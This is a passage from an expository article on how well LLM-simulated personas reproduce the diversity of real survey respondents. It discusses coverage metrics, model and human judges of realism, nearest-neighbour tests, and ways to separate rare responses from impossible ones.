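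Reweighting changes only how many simulated people have each profile, so even perfect weights would leave people with the same profile too alike. *Answering the persona, not the person* simulated 14,000 Europeans, each based on one real survey respondent, and asked them 15 questions. With the total variance of real people's answers set to 1, differences between profiles accounted for 0.19, leaving 0.81 among people who share a profile. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same scale, profiles accounted for 0.62 and only about 0.27 was left. Asking the models again didn't help much, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people with the same profile.

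### The axes, the questionnaires and the judges

The search looks for differences only along the axes it is given, which a language model chooses. For American conspiracy theories, Gemini chose three axes, covering theories about history, about science and medicine, and about politics. All three describe what people believe rather than why they believe it. A lonely man who found friends in a conspiracy forum and a nurse who lost faith in her hospital could have the same position on all three axes, so including both would not add to the diversity the search measures.

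One remedy is to avoid named axes. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, divided the embeddings of persona descriptions into 1,024 cells. An existing collection of personas filled 62.3% of the cells, and a search that picks among the discovered cells with equal probability filled 96.5%. They proved that the search eventually finds every cell the model can reach, but it may take a very long time to find a cell if the model rarely writes descriptions that belong there. The proof covers only the descriptions, and varied descriptions don't guarantee varied answers.

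Moon and colleagues also show that seeking only extremes covers the rest of the collection poorly. When they picked the personas that were furthest apart, just 0.5% of the collection had a close match in the selected set, compared with 59% for a random selection.

Another remedy is to compare simulated people with real ones during the search. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) does this for simulated customers who talk to an AI agent. Its search scores each conversation on 19 features, such as words per turn and how often the customer objects, and rewards programs when every real customer has a similar simulated one and vice versa. A search that started from difficult traits, such as terseness and frustration, ended with similar scores to one that started from polite, trusting and patient traits. With enough human data, the choice of starting traits may therefore matter less.

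A more serious weakness is that high coverage on the questionnaires is weak evidence of varied behaviour. Some evolved personas contain their own scores. Elias, for example, mentions that his sense of threat from AI is "sky-high at 0.91", and a model can turn that into "strongly agree" without any insight into him. The standing suggestions to Gemini also included adding opinions to the personas "to ensure they are measurable by questionnaire".

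Paglieri and colleagues have some evidence from open-ended tasks that evolved personas behave in more varied ways. After an imaginary car crash, personas from the other sources stayed polite even when their cars were badly damaged. Some evolved personas argued until one demanded the police, while others offered each other water and biscuits. The evolved personas' conversations and jokes were also more varied, as measured by embeddings.

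Still, the same person may shout at a stranger after a crash and be patient at work. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that situations bring out different identities in one person. Under two assumptions, they prove that fixed personas, however detailed, can't reproduce the part of behaviour that is specific to a population and its circumstances. The evolved personas' rules for particular situations may help, but nobody has tested whether these personas change from one situation to the next as people do.

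Models also judged whether the personas were realistic. Three of them accepted between 93.0% and 99.2% of 1,000 personas. The few they rejected included a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund professional, though some real people surely fit that description. In the food-app test, the personas with only a name got the highest plausibility score and found the fewest problems. Models that judge plausibility may give higher scores to typical people.

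Human judges are a better check. For *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, 16 people read 87 conversations without knowing who had written the customer's side. They judged the evolved customers to be human 80.4% of the time, real customers 80.0% and the ordinary simulator 46.5%. But passing for human in a chat is easier than behaving like a particular kind of human. In a test based on real chatbot conversations, the classifier that guided the search rated evolved users just as human-like as real ones, but they scored only 49.7% on a separate measure of how closely their average behaviour matched people's, compared with 81.4% for real users.

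The simulated customers were still useful. An agent trained partly on conversations with them completed 36.4% of tasks for real people, compared with 29.5% for one trained only with the ordinary simulator.

### Telling a rare response from an impossible one

The figure of 98% inside the human range comes from a nearest-neighbour test. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) describes a version designed for images, which counts a generated example as realistic if it falls inside the sphere around at least one real example. Xiao and colleagues' Coverage score uses the same spheres, and the large spheres around unusual people can contain simulated people who resemble nobody. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* proposes counting how many spheres contain each generated example, so that one outlier's sphere adds little to the score.

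Averaging can also hide personas whose answers contradict each other. Paglieri and colleagues reduce each persona's answers to one score per trait. A persona who strongly agrees both that she is talkative and that she is quiet would get a middling score for sociability and look ordinary.

Kumagae and Kaneko avoid this by comparing complete sets of answers. Alongside the coverage gap, they calculate an off-support ratio, based on the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one. It should also be about 1. On the World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 70B had a coverage gap of 1.28 and an off-support ratio of 0.72, so its simulated people were close to some real people but missed others. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano had an off-support ratio of 1.17, so some of its simulated people were unusually far from any real person.

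Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people who fake mental illness. The MMPI-2, a personality test with 567 true-or-false statements, has scales made of statements that few people endorse. Endorsing one means little, but endorsing many is suspicious. Suppose 5% of honest people endorse each of 20 unrelated statements. An honest person would endorse one on average, and only about 1 in 3,000 would endorse six or more.

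The choice of comparison group matters a great deal, because answers that are rare in one group may be common in another. *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* (De Marchi and Balboni, 2018) explains that honest prisoners often scored high on the original scales for detecting faked mental illness, probably because of their circumstances. Psychologists therefore built a new scale from statements that are rare among prisoners too. Similarly, a simulated night cleaner may look impossible when compared with a sample of office workers.

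Tests that detect obvious fakes may miss subtle ones. In De Marchi and Balboni's study, the MMPI-2 scales identified prisoners who had been told to fake an illness, but didn't significantly distinguish genuine patients from prisoners suspected of faking.

A stricter safeguard is to allow only combinations of traits that occur among real people. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses this rule for simulated users, who vary in traits such as expertise, vagueness and how much they push back. The rule prevents invented combinations but also excludes real ones that are missing from the sample of people used. A combination found in one person in 1,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500.

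Someone who wants to keep rare people and remove impossible ones could combine these checks:

1. Collect complete sets of answers from the population of interest, and deliberately recruit unusual people.
2. Hold some of these people back, and measure how far each is from the nearest person in the rest of the sample.
3. Flag simulated people who are further from anyone real than nearly all the held-out people are.
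4. Ask each flagged persona the same questions again in different words, and remove those that contradict themselves more often than people do.
5. For the rest, look for real people who fit the description, and ask them the same questions.

The last step is necessary because a sample can prove that some people give a response, but not that nobody does. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen people gives a certain answer, we can be 95% confident only that no more than about 0.3% of the population would give it. In a country with 50 million adults, 0.3% is 150,000 people.
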